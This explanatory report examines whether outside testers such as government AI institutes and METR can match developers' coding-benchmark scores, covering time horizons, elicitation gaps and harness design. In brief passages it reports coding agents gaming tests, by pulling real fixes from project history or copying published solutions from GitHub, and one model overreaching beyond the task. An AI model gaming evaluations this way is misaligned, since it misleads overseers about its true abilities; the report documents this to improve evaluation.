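# Can outside testers reproduce the best coding performance of AI developers?

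## What outside testers try to reproduce

AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind measure how well their newest models write software, and so do a few outside testers, meaning government institutes and independent evaluators. A developer can run an unreleased model with private tools and as much computing power as it is willing to pay for. An outside tester usually gets a fixed version of the model, brings its own software and has a few weeks at most. Its scores can therefore be lower than the developer's on the same tasks.

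Companies treat certain levels of AI ability as warning signs, and a government can do the same, so it matters whether anyone outside a company could measure that its coding agents had reached such a level. In a similar case, Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR read the result as a sign that Anthropic had already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. A tester without access to the internal data would have had to reach that conclusion by testing public models.

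### A model, a harness and one bug

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, processing it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words turned into numbers. On its own it cannot open a file or run a test. A coding agent is a language model plus a harness, the software that gives the model tools for such tasks, manages the text it receives, calls it repeatedly and decides when to stop. Many sources call the harness a scaffold, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes a field that has not settled on either word.

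One sample task in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* is to fix a login check that fails when the password field is empty. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex works, and an agent following that pattern would fix the bug roughly as follows.

1. The harness builds a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and the bug report.
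2. The model produces a tool call, for example a command to print the login code.
3. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model.
4. The model produces an edit and then a command to run the tests. One test fails, and the harness adds the error message to the prompt.
5. The model produces a second edit. The cycle of reading, acting and observing repeats until the model's response contains no tool call, only a message that the work is done.

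A harness can also end the run early if the agent uses up its token budget, the amount of text it may read and write in one attempt.

Each round makes the prompt longer, and every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill that window. Codex then replaces the history with a shorter version. If the harness leaves a failed fix out of that version, the agent may try it again.

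Designs vary a good deal. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding harnesses and found between zero and 37 tools for the model to call, and seven strategies for shortening the history. Seven of the 13 rely mainly on the simple loop above, while others run fixed pipelines or search through a tree of candidate fixes. So a coding score never belongs to the model alone. As Anthropic notes, anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the harness and the model working together. (The separate software that hands out test tasks and grades the answers also goes by the name "evaluation harness". In what follows, "harness" always means the software around the model.)

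### Who the outside testers are

The AI Security Institute, a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests advanced models, often before release. It has no legal power to make a company share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays reports that these two leading companies might stop sharing theirs.

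Its American counterpart is a division of the Commerce Department. Older documents call it CAISI, but its current name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes it as a tiny office that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

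METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is independent of government. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have supplied it with model access and tokens. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes benchmark results for many models, but it takes its numbers for the most important measure below directly from METR, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains.

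### Why coding ability can serve as an alarm

A coding trigger is a stated level of AI coding ability that should prompt a warning, a report or government action once a model reaches it. Coding matters in particular because AI researchers write programs to prepare data, train models and analyse experiments. An agent that can do long stretches of this work can help build its own successor faster. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports that some economic models predict this could compress many years of progress into months. If they are right, a government that waits for the effects to show would have very little time to respond.

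Timing the trigger is difficult. METR (2026), reviewing a risk report by Anthropic, objected that the company's argument overlooked the chance of a substantial speed-up well before AI research is fully automated. If that happened, a trigger set at full automation would go off after much of the acceleration. Coding ability comes earlier, and testers can measure it with tasks that a computer grades. The UK's AI Security Institute writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A test that begins when a model is ready for customers may therefore come too late for this type of trigger.

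### Reading a time horizon off a curve

A trigger needs a unit, and the most widely cited one is METR's time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it with 170 tasks. One nine-minute task was to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task was to make a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster. The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, ran each agent about eight times on each task, and fitted a curve to the results:

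p(success) = σ( β × (log H − log t) )

Here t is the time the task takes a human, H is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals H, the term in brackets is zero, so the probability is one half.

Suppose the fit for some agent gives H = 2 hours and β = 0.6, with logarithms to base 2. (The values are invented.) The curve then predicts:

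| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

The 50% horizon is two hours. A government that wanted more reliability could use the 80% horizon, which for this curve is about 24 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that a fivefold drop like this is typical of real models.

The time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can run unattended, since agents usually finish much faster than people do. The odds of success also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean even odds on every two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed on another third.

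A model's estimated time horizon also depends on the curve fitted to its results. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an estimated horizon of 59 minutes although it solved almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. It solved none of the tasks lasting two to four hours, and those failures pulled the whole curve down. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs with a more flexible curve and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is thus much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Recent models have horizons far beyond 30 minutes. METR warned in May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Kinniment, Shetty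 and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

The formula defines H for an agent. This matters for outside testing because giving the same model a different harness or a larger token budget can change H, possibly enough to cross a trigger's threshold.

### The elicitation gap

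Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through prompting, harness, compute or fine-tuning (further training on a chosen kind of task). Under-elicitation means measuring less than the model can do because that work was incomplete. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) gives a clear example from an earlier generation of models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, with a deliberately simple harness, and 62.2% with the best public harness known to use it.

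*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, says elicitation should aim to match what a motivated bad actor would probably achieve. It acknowledges that there is no clear point at which elicitation is sufficient, because there is always another way to improve a score. For a coding trigger, the target is higher because testers must match the developer's own performance, and the developer employs the people who built the model.

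To make the comparison exact, write performance as S(model, harness, budget, tasks), where the budget covers tokens, the number of attempts and the number of agents working at once. The developer can choose from its own collection of models, harnesses and budgets. The tester chooses from a smaller collection. On the same tasks at the same date,

elicitation gap = max S over the developer's options − max S over the tester's options

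If the developer can try everything the tester can, the developer's best result will be at least as good as the tester's. The two will be equal if the developer's additional options do not help.

The gap is between the best score the developer can get and the best score outsiders can get, but published scores are often lower than these. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) collects results for one Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The model scored 58.0% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, and 79.8% in ForgeCode, another company's harness. Taking the first figure as Anthropic's best would suggest that outsiders were ahead, but Anthropic could presumably have run its model in ForgeCode too. The difference between two published scores is therefore sometimes a bad estimate of the gap.

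It is tempting to split the gap into a share for the harness, a share for the budget and a share for the model, and then add them up. This generally fails, because the parts interact. Consider an invented case with one model:

| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Simple harness | 40% | 45% |
| Better harness | 45% | 65% |

The tester scores 40% and the developer 65%, a gap of 25 points. Upgrading only the tester's harness adds 5 points, and upgrading only the token budget also adds 5, for a total of 10. Removing only the better harness from the developer's setup lowers the score by 20 points, and removing only the large budget also lowers it by 20, for a total of 40. Neither total matches the 25-point gap, plausibly because the simple harness fills its context window early and cannot use the additional tokens, while the better one can.

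In real agents, a harness's effect depends on the model inside it. Fan and colleagues, whose work Gorinova and colleagues cite, found that the same harness used a token budget three to seven times as effectively with some models as with others. Developers may also train a model on particular tool conventions, so a harness that suits one model may hamper another. In the SWE-bench Verified example, the top harnesses tended to use more compute as well as better-adapted prompts, so the 29-point difference is not due to the harness alone.

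### Older models and unlike tasks

People use "the gap" loosely for several different shortfalls, and the remedies differ.

When tester and developer hold the same model, any difference in their results comes from harness, budget and skill, and more elicitation work can shrink it. Fine-tuning complicates this comparison. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that makes already accessible behaviour more likely from training that extends what a model can do. If a developer's private fine-tune adds new capability, the tester has correctly measured a weaker model rather than under-elicited the same one. This distinction matters for judging the tester's work, but much less for a trigger, since the stronger version exists either way.

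A tester may instead have an older model than the developer, who can use unreleased models internally. Tuning an older public release will not recover what the newer model can do, so the tester needs access to the newer model or must extrapolate. The formula above still counts this difference as part of the elicitation gap, because the developer's options include the newest model and the tester's do not. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's recent acceleration is visible only when its internal models are included on the chart. Academic testing also lags. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of 4,766 evaluation papers summarised in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), found the median paper 10.85 points behind the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The audit's term "publication elicitation gap" covers late publication, limited access and poor reporting,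 so it is broader than the elicitation gap defined here.

Test tasks can also differ from the developer's real work. This difference would remain even if both sides got identical scores, so it is not an elicitation gap. Kwa and colleagues gave issues from METR's own code to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times longer than the code's maintainers. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times and were worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted. A task that takes a newcomer four hours may therefore take the developer's staff well under an hour. Gorinova and colleagues cite a study of 456,000 code changes that agents proposed to real projects. Acceptance rates ranged from 35% to 64%, compared with headline scores above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. The comparison is rough because the agents and tasks were not the same.

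In these examples, the mismatch makes test scores overstate the agents' ability, whereas under-elicitation makes scores understate it. The two errors can partly cancel in a given measurement, but they are not necessarily similar in size. A tester who matched the developer's score exactly would still have to establish how well that score indicates the speed of research inside the company.

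## Developers' reported coding scores and independent reruns

The most direct way to measure the gap between developers' and outside testers' results is to compare their scores for the same model on the same coding benchmark. For models released in 2026, the two scores usually differ by no more than about four points. The differences are larger for OpenAI's models than for Anthropic's, and much of that is due to the choice of harness.

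### The same model, scored twice

SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks based on real software projects. Developers are moving to it as their models approach the maximum score on SWE-bench Verified. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS, a non-profit separate from the government's CAISI), presents CAIS's own runs alongside the companies' figures. For Terminal-Bench, independent scores come from the benchmark's public leaderboard and from the testing company Vals AI, in its *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) and *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026).

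The developers' own figures are more scattered. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) collects them for Terminal-Bench 2.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives them for version 3.0, which the card calls FrontierBench v0.1. There's AI For That's *Terminal-Bench Hard* lists self-reported scores for version 2.0. The label "Hard" seems to be a mistake, since the site's 75.1% for GPT-5.4 matches the Terminal-Bench 2.0 score that *Terminal-Bench 2.0* attributes to OpenAI.

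In the table, "company harness" means OpenAI's Codex CLI or Anthropic's Claude Code. "Simple harness" means Terminus 2, which gives the model a command line and no other tools. All scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | Model | Developer's score | Independent, company harness | Independent, simple harness | Independent source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | GPT-5.4 | 57.7 | 54.7 | 50.5 | CAIS |
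| SWE-bench Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4 | 50.7 | 38.3 | CAIS |
| SWE-bench Pro | GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4 | 52.1 | 37.4 | CAIS |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4 | – | 56.7 | CAIS |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GPT-5.5 | 82.7 | – | 73.2 | Vals AI |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.4 | – | 68.5 | Vals AI |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPT-5.5 | 88.0 | 83.4 | 78.2 | Terminal-Bench |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8 | – | 85.8 | Vals AI |
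| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Claude Fable 5 | 84.3 | 83.1 | 80.4 | Terminal-Bench |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.7 | 78.9 | – | Terminal-Bench |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Claude Opus 5 | 44.4 | 43.3 | – | Harbor, cited by Anthropic |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Claude Fable 5 | 33.7 | 33.8 | – | Terminal-Bench |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.7 | 21.1 | – | Terminal-Bench |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 17 | 14.6 | – | Terminal-Bench |

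Harbor is the software that runs Terminal-Bench. Its Opus 5 run presumably used Claude Code, as the leaderboard's other Claude runs did.

The settings behind these scores differ too. A dash here means that no figure accompanies the score.

| Who ran the tests | Harness | Attempts per task | Limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A specialised one, for GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 | – | – |
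| Anthropic, Terminal-Bench 2.0 (Mythos Preview) | Terminus 2 | 5 | 1 million tokens |
| Anthropic, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 3.0 | mini-SWE-agent, another simple public harness | 5 | Context window of at most 1 million tokens |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard | Codex CLI, Claude Code, Terminus 2 | 5 | – |
| CAIS | Codex CLI, Terminus 2 | – | 100 minutes |
| Vals AI, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminus 2 | 3, judging by 267 runs of 89 tasks | 128,000 output tokens per response |

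Anthropic's scores are averages over the attempts, not the best of five.

The median difference between the developer's score and the higher independent score in each row is just under two points, in the developer's favour. It is about three points for the OpenAI models and one for the Anthropic models, most likely because Anthropic produced most of its figures with simple public harnesses that outsiders can download and run. For example, Vals AI used Terminus 2 to test Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Its score was within a point of Anthropic's for Opus 4.7 but 9.5 points below OpenAI's for GPT-5.5.

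In three rows, outside testers got higher scores than the developer. Anthropic also ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 3.0 with mini-SWE-agent and got 37.5%, while the leaderboard lists 34.4% for the same model in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. As with Claude Code and ForgeCode, the company's own harness did not give the best result.

Independent testers also disagree with one another. Vals AI scored Claude Fable 5.1 at 85.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists it at 91.4%. GPT-6 Astra's scores are closer together, at 87.3% from Vals AI, 87.4% in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* and 89.9% from Artificial Analysis. Scores therefore differ by about three to six points even among independent testers, so a single outside score is a poor guide to the best result outsiders can get.

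### Chinese models on a government's own servers

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, allow a cleaner comparison. CAISI, as the American institute was then called, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own servers. It tested the same models the developers had, without a company filter, but used its own harness and token budget for coding.

CAISI (2026) measured DeepSeek V4 Pro at 74% on SWE-bench Verified. Techyon's *Analyzing the Performance Gap* gives 80.6%, apparently DeepSeek's own figure. Results for the American models that CAISI tested in the same way can help show whether this shortfall of six or seven points is unusual. Their developers' scores come from R&D World (2026) and, for Opus 4.6, from *Frontier Lag*. The CAISI scores with error margins are from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

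| Model, SWE-bench Verified | Developer's score | CAISI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9 | 89.6 ± 1.4 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8 | 79 | about 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.6 | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 7.0 |

CAISI's score is lower every time. The institute acknowledges that its results on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', and says the likely reasons are its system prompt, harness and token budget. CAISI did reproduce DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, which suggests that the model was running properly. The shortfall therefore probably comes from the agentic part of the test. Two to four points of DeepSeek's seven-point gap look like CAISI's usual shortfall. The rest could come from a harness that works poorly with DeepSeek, or from chance, since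 the margin of error is almost three points.

CAISI used the basic agent loop in Inspect, a testing framework from the UK institute, and allowed 500,000 "weighted" tokens per task:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

The last term counts text that the harness sends again on every call. In a hypothetical run, an agent writes 150,000 tokens and reads 400,000 distinct tokens, and its repeated prompts total 10 million. It has used 150,000 + 92,000 + 200,000 = 442,000 weighted tokens, which is close to the limit. Epoch AI allows two million tokens on the same benchmark but counts them differently, so the two limits are hard to compare.

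A small detail from the developer can noticeably change a model's scores. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt published by Z.ai that only specifies the format of the answer, and found scores 5–10% lower without it. Nothing similar is on record for the coding tests, but the example shows that a tester with full possession of a model can still fail to elicit its best performance.

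CAISI also uses PortBench, a private benchmark in which models rewrite command-line programs in another programming language. DeepSeek V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 5 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 16 on PortBench. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench against 60% for Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had placed it between the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability. The scores alone can't explain why the Chinese models compare less well on PortBench. They may have become unusually good at the public benchmarks by training on similar or leaked tasks. Alternatively, PortBench may be harder and separate models more, or CAISI's harness may happen to suit the American models.

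Testing models in the same harness helps rank them. In late 2025 CAISI scored Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking at 56.2% on SWE-bench Verified, against 63.0% for GPT-5 and 66.7% for Claude Opus 4, and an equal shortfall in all three scores would not change their order. It could, however, change whether a model reaches a coding trigger set at an absolute level. Sometimes there is no independent coding score. When *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out, Moonshot had not yet released the weights, and the institutes ran only a selection of cyber tests because of how the model was hosted.

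### Other reasons for a difference

Some of the difference between two scores has nothing to do with elicitation.

Chance is one cause of the differences between developers' scores and independent reruns. On 731 tasks, with one attempt at each and a success rate near 50%, a score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 731), or about 1.8 points. The three-point difference between OpenAI's score for GPT-5.4 and CAIS's Codex run could well be due to chance.

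Testers also leave out different tasks, usually because some fail to run on their machines. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks for GPT-5, Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Epoch uses 484. A model that scored 75% on 477 tasks would score about 3.5 points lower on the full set if it failed all 23 omitted tasks. The actual effect seems tiny, since applying Epoch's exclusions to GPT-5 mini moves its score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

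Faulty tasks matter more, at least when developers and outside testers use different versions of a benchmark. Terminal-Bench 2.1 fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, some of which had time or memory limits too tight for a valid solution to finish. GPT-5.5 with Terminus 2 scored 73.2% on the old version and 78.2% on the new one, though different testers ran them. Comparing OpenAI's score on one version with an outside tester's score on the other would introduce an error of about five points.

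CAIS also found that agents with a command line could cheat, or come close to it, by looking up the real fix in a project's edit history or downloading the repaired code from GitHub. It blocked both routes. A developer that left them open would get a higher score without better elicitation, but CAIS doesn't say whether this happened in OpenAI's or Anthropic's runs. Contaminated training data raises the developer's and the outsider's scores alike, because its effect stays with the model. It therefore hardly affects the difference between them, though both scores may overstate what the model can do on new problems. Weak tests have a similar effect. Gorinova and colleagues cite one audit of SWE-bench in which about 31% of passes relied on insufficient tests.

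Safety filters can make a public model weaker than the one its developer runs. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same weights, but Fable's filters redirect some requests to the older Opus 4.8. Digital Applied (2026) reports from Anthropic's system card that this happened in 20.9% of Fable's Terminal-Bench trials. Fable scored 84.3% and Mythos 88.0%. For the later Fable 5.1, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) calculates that the Terminal-Bench 2.1 score would drop from 85.0% to 79.0% if tasks completed with a fallback model's help counted as failures. CAISI avoided part of this problem with the American models by testing them with the companies' system-level filters switched off.

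Finally, companies choose what to publish. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) describes how developers now compare models largely in press releases and company blogs, using selected benchmarks, instead of in peer-reviewed papers. DeepSeek V4 Pro looked level with two-month-old American models on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report, but about eight months behind on the suite CAISI had fixed in advance.

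The gap between two models also depends on which run is cited. In OpenAI's chart for Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.5 scores 88.0% and Opus 4.8 scores 78.9%, a lead of 9.1 points. On the public leaderboard, with each model in its own company's harness, GPT-5.5 leads by 4.5 points. In Anthropic's tests with mini-SWE-agent, Opus 4.8 scored slightly higher, at 82.7% to GPT-5.5's roughly 81%.

### The share due to elicitation

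For four OpenAI models, the first table has the three scores needed for a rough estimate. The share of the difference that disappears when the tester switches from the simple harness to OpenAI's own is

(company-harness score − simple-harness score) / (developer's score − simple-harness score)

| Model | Total difference | Removed by switching harness | Share | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.2 | 4.2 | 58% | 3.0 |
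| GPT-5.4 mini | 16.1 | 12.4 | 77% | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 15.0 | 14.7 | 98% | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.8 | 5.2 | 53% | 4.6 |

The harness, one element of elicitation, therefore accounts for between about half and nearly all of the difference. The rest may come partly from other elements of elicitation, such as a better prompt or a larger token budget, along with chance and CAIS's blocking of leaked answers. For most of the Claude models, the total difference is too small for a percentage to mean much.

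Outsiders can also use Codex CLI, so only the gap that remains with it, up to about five points, counts towards the elicitation gap for these four models. But a tester who uses only a simple harness will miss 7 to 16 points. A government that reads a low score therefore needs to know which harness the tester used.

### How far academic papers lag

Academic evaluations are much further from the developers' best results. The September 2026 version of *Frontier Lag*, by David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor, puts the median paper's lag at 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, based on 12,668 papers. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The lag is growing by about four points a year.

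That median depends heavily on a guess about when the tests were run. Most papers don't give a test date, so the audit uses 180 days before publication. Other assumptions put the median anywhere from 3.8 to 14.8 points, and it is only 3.5 among the 746 papers with a stated date and a ranked model, but the typical paper is behind in every version of the calculation. The papers that give dates may be more careful in other ways too, so the true figure for the whole literature could be well above 3.5 points.

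The audit also found that only 1.2% of the papers whose full text the authors could check disclosed every setting that applied to their model, such as reasoning mode, tools and harness. Coding papers had the highest rate, at 2.4%, but only about 5% of them stated an evaluation date, compared with 28% of papers in medicine. Without these details, readers usually can't tell whether a low score is due to a weak model or a poor test setup.

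*Frontier Lag* illustrates how such choices might compound by applying nine downgrades, including an older model, no reasoning and a poorer harness, to Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified. Multiplying their effects gives a score of 9.9%, or 12% of the original. This does not measure the elicitation gap, because only three of the nine steps rest on direct comparisons, and each of those also changes the model. Multiplying also assumes that the steps are independent, which the authors call a simplification.

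Academic results lag mostly because researchers test old or cheap models, so a government could avoid most of this lag by testing current ones. The lag matters for a coding trigger mainly if officials rely on published papers to learn what AI can do.

### Private results

All of these comparisons use scores that somebody chose to publish, for models that a company had released or at least described. Coverage of the newest models is patchy. The software company Morph notes that Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra are missing from Scale AI's standardised SWE-bench Pro leaderboards, where the top score is 61.5%. An aggregator of companies' own figures lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 89.9%. The 28-point difference is almost no evidence about elicitation, because the two scores belong to different models. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that Artificial Analysis has replaced SWE-bench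 Pro in its indices with a newer benchmark.

A developer can also publish a lower score than it knows its model can reach. The company Cognition ran Claude Opus 5 on FrontierCode, its benchmark of whether code changes are good enough to merge. The score declined at the highest effort settings because the model made more changes than the task required. Anthropic found that a brief instruction to stay within the task recovered most of the lost performance, but it kept the official scores, without the instruction, in its system card. Outsiders could add this instruction themselves. For a web research test in the same document, however, Anthropic ran Opus 5 with an effort setting that it has not released, so outsiders cannot use it.

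## The harness: what the software around the model adds

Published scores give only a rough idea of how much the harness matters, because other settings usually differ too. Controlled experiments run one model on the same tasks and change only the software around it. With recent models, the choice between good public harnesses usually changes a coding score by less than five points. The difference is sometimes larger, and in one test at Anthropic an experimental harness more than doubled a model's best result.

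### What each part does to a score

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) examines the source code of eleven harnesses and finds the same seven parts in nearly all of them: the agent loop, the connection to the model, tools, context management, safety controls, coordination of subagents, and ways for users to add features. The smallest harness, mini-SWE-agent, has a core of about 100 lines. Its reported scores on SWE-bench Verified are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger, because most of the extra code in larger systems handles safety, the user interface and extensions.

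In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a small harness and switched parts off one at a time to measure what each contributed. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks that four models solved with a context window of 128,000 tokens. The number after "Nemotron-3" is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | All parts | No context management | No planning list | Command line only |
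|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2 | 24.8 | 13.6 | 10.2 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0 | 40.2 | 46.6 | 42.4 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8 | 59.8 | 67.8 | 69.4 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6 | 67.4 | 69.0 | 45.4 |

These models are much weaker than the best current ones, so the figures are more useful for understanding how each part works than for predicting what it would add to a frontier model.

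**Tools** are the actions that the harness offers the model. A command line can do almost everything, but the model has to be good at using it. When given only a command line, the smallest Nemotron model kept calling file tools that weren't available, and 66% of its Terminal-Bench runs ended that way. Without the special tools, the largest Nemotron model packed several operations into each command, scored 3.6 points higher on SWE-bench Verified, and cost about half as much. Mistral's model scored 23 points lower on SWE-bench Verified without the special tools, but almost 7 points higher on Terminal-Bench, where agents do most of their work in the command line.

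A tool can also raise a score without making the agent better at coding. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that a frontier model with web access had copied the published solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

**Context management** shortens the history so that the prompt fits the context window. In experiments by Fan and colleagues, it added an average of 36 points on SWE-bench Verified with a window of 32,000 tokens, because 79% of runs without it overflowed and ended early. With 128,000 tokens, the average benefit was under 3 points. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) used a window of 20,480 tokens. Shortening old tool output and intervening when the agent stalled raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169. Some current models have windows of a million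 tokens, so a tester using one should lose much less from a lack of context management, at least on tasks of this length.

To get a model's best performance, the harness has to use the whole context window, and even the model's developer can evidently get this wrong. While testing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a bug that had limited models with a million-token window to 200,000 tokens, and it reran the affected tests for Opus 4.6.

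**Planning lists** are to-do lists that the harness keeps visible to the model. A list nearly doubled the smallest Nemotron model's score and cut the share of its runs that ended before it had edited anything from 69% to 28%. The two strongest models scored 2.0 and 0.4 points lower with a list, but cost about 30% less to run because they spent fewer steps rechecking finished work. A list can also keep an agent on a bad plan. METR describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 reached the last of four planned steps with a poor solution and submitted it instead of going back.

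**Subagents** are additional copies of the model that work on part of a task with their own prompts. They can search in parallel and keep long search results out of the main agent's history, but the main agent then depends on their reports. Fan and colleagues did not test subagents, and comparisons of complete harnesses can't isolate their effect because the harnesses also differ in other ways.

**Retries** deal with failures that may have little to do with the model's ability, such as a request that times out or a response that reaches its length limit. Claude Code prompts the model to continue when a response hits the limit, while OpenCode, a popular open-source harness, does not. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) found that 34 of OpenCode's runs with the model Qwen3.8-27B ended at the limit, and 33 of them failed. OpenCode trailed the two other harnesses by 8 to 9 points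 with that model. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased successes from 86 to 99 out of 146. This supports the idea that the limit contributed to the gap, but the increase could still be chance.

**Stopping rules** determine when a run ends. Most harnesses stop when the model no longer calls a tool, so an agent that pauses to ask a question may end its own run. Hermes, another open-source harness, sends the agent back to work if it has changed code without testing it. This rule seems sensible, since Dan and colleagues found that the odds of success were about twice as high when an agent ran tests after its last edit. However, better runs may just be more likely to include a final test. Other rules catch agents that repeat themselves. OpenHands checks for five patterns of repetition, whereas Barbaste and colleagues found no such automatic check in Claude Code or Codex.

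### Four harnesses at work

METR makes most of its time-horizon measurements with two harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. The table compares them with the commercial products that sceptics think METR should use. It combines METR's description from February 2026 with what Barbaste and colleagues found in the July versions of Codex and Claude Code.

| | ReAct | Triframe | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
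| Planning | Left to the model | An adviser suggests a strategy before every action | The prompt asks for a to-do list on long tasks | The prompt asks for a to-do list on long tasks |
| Choosing an action | The model picks one | Several copies propose actions and others rate them | The model picks | The model picks |
| Carrying it out | The harness runs it | The harness runs only the top-rated one | The harness can run several tool calls at once | The harness runs safe calls, such as file reads, together and edits one at a time |
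| Delegating work | No | Fixed roles only | Yes, in the July version | Yes, whenever the main agent chooses |

On the login bug from earlier, ReAct follows the simple loop already described. In Triframe, an adviser suggests where to look before the agent has opened any files. Several copies of the model then each propose a first action, and several more compare the proposals. The harness carries out the winning proposal and repeats the process, so each action takes several model calls.

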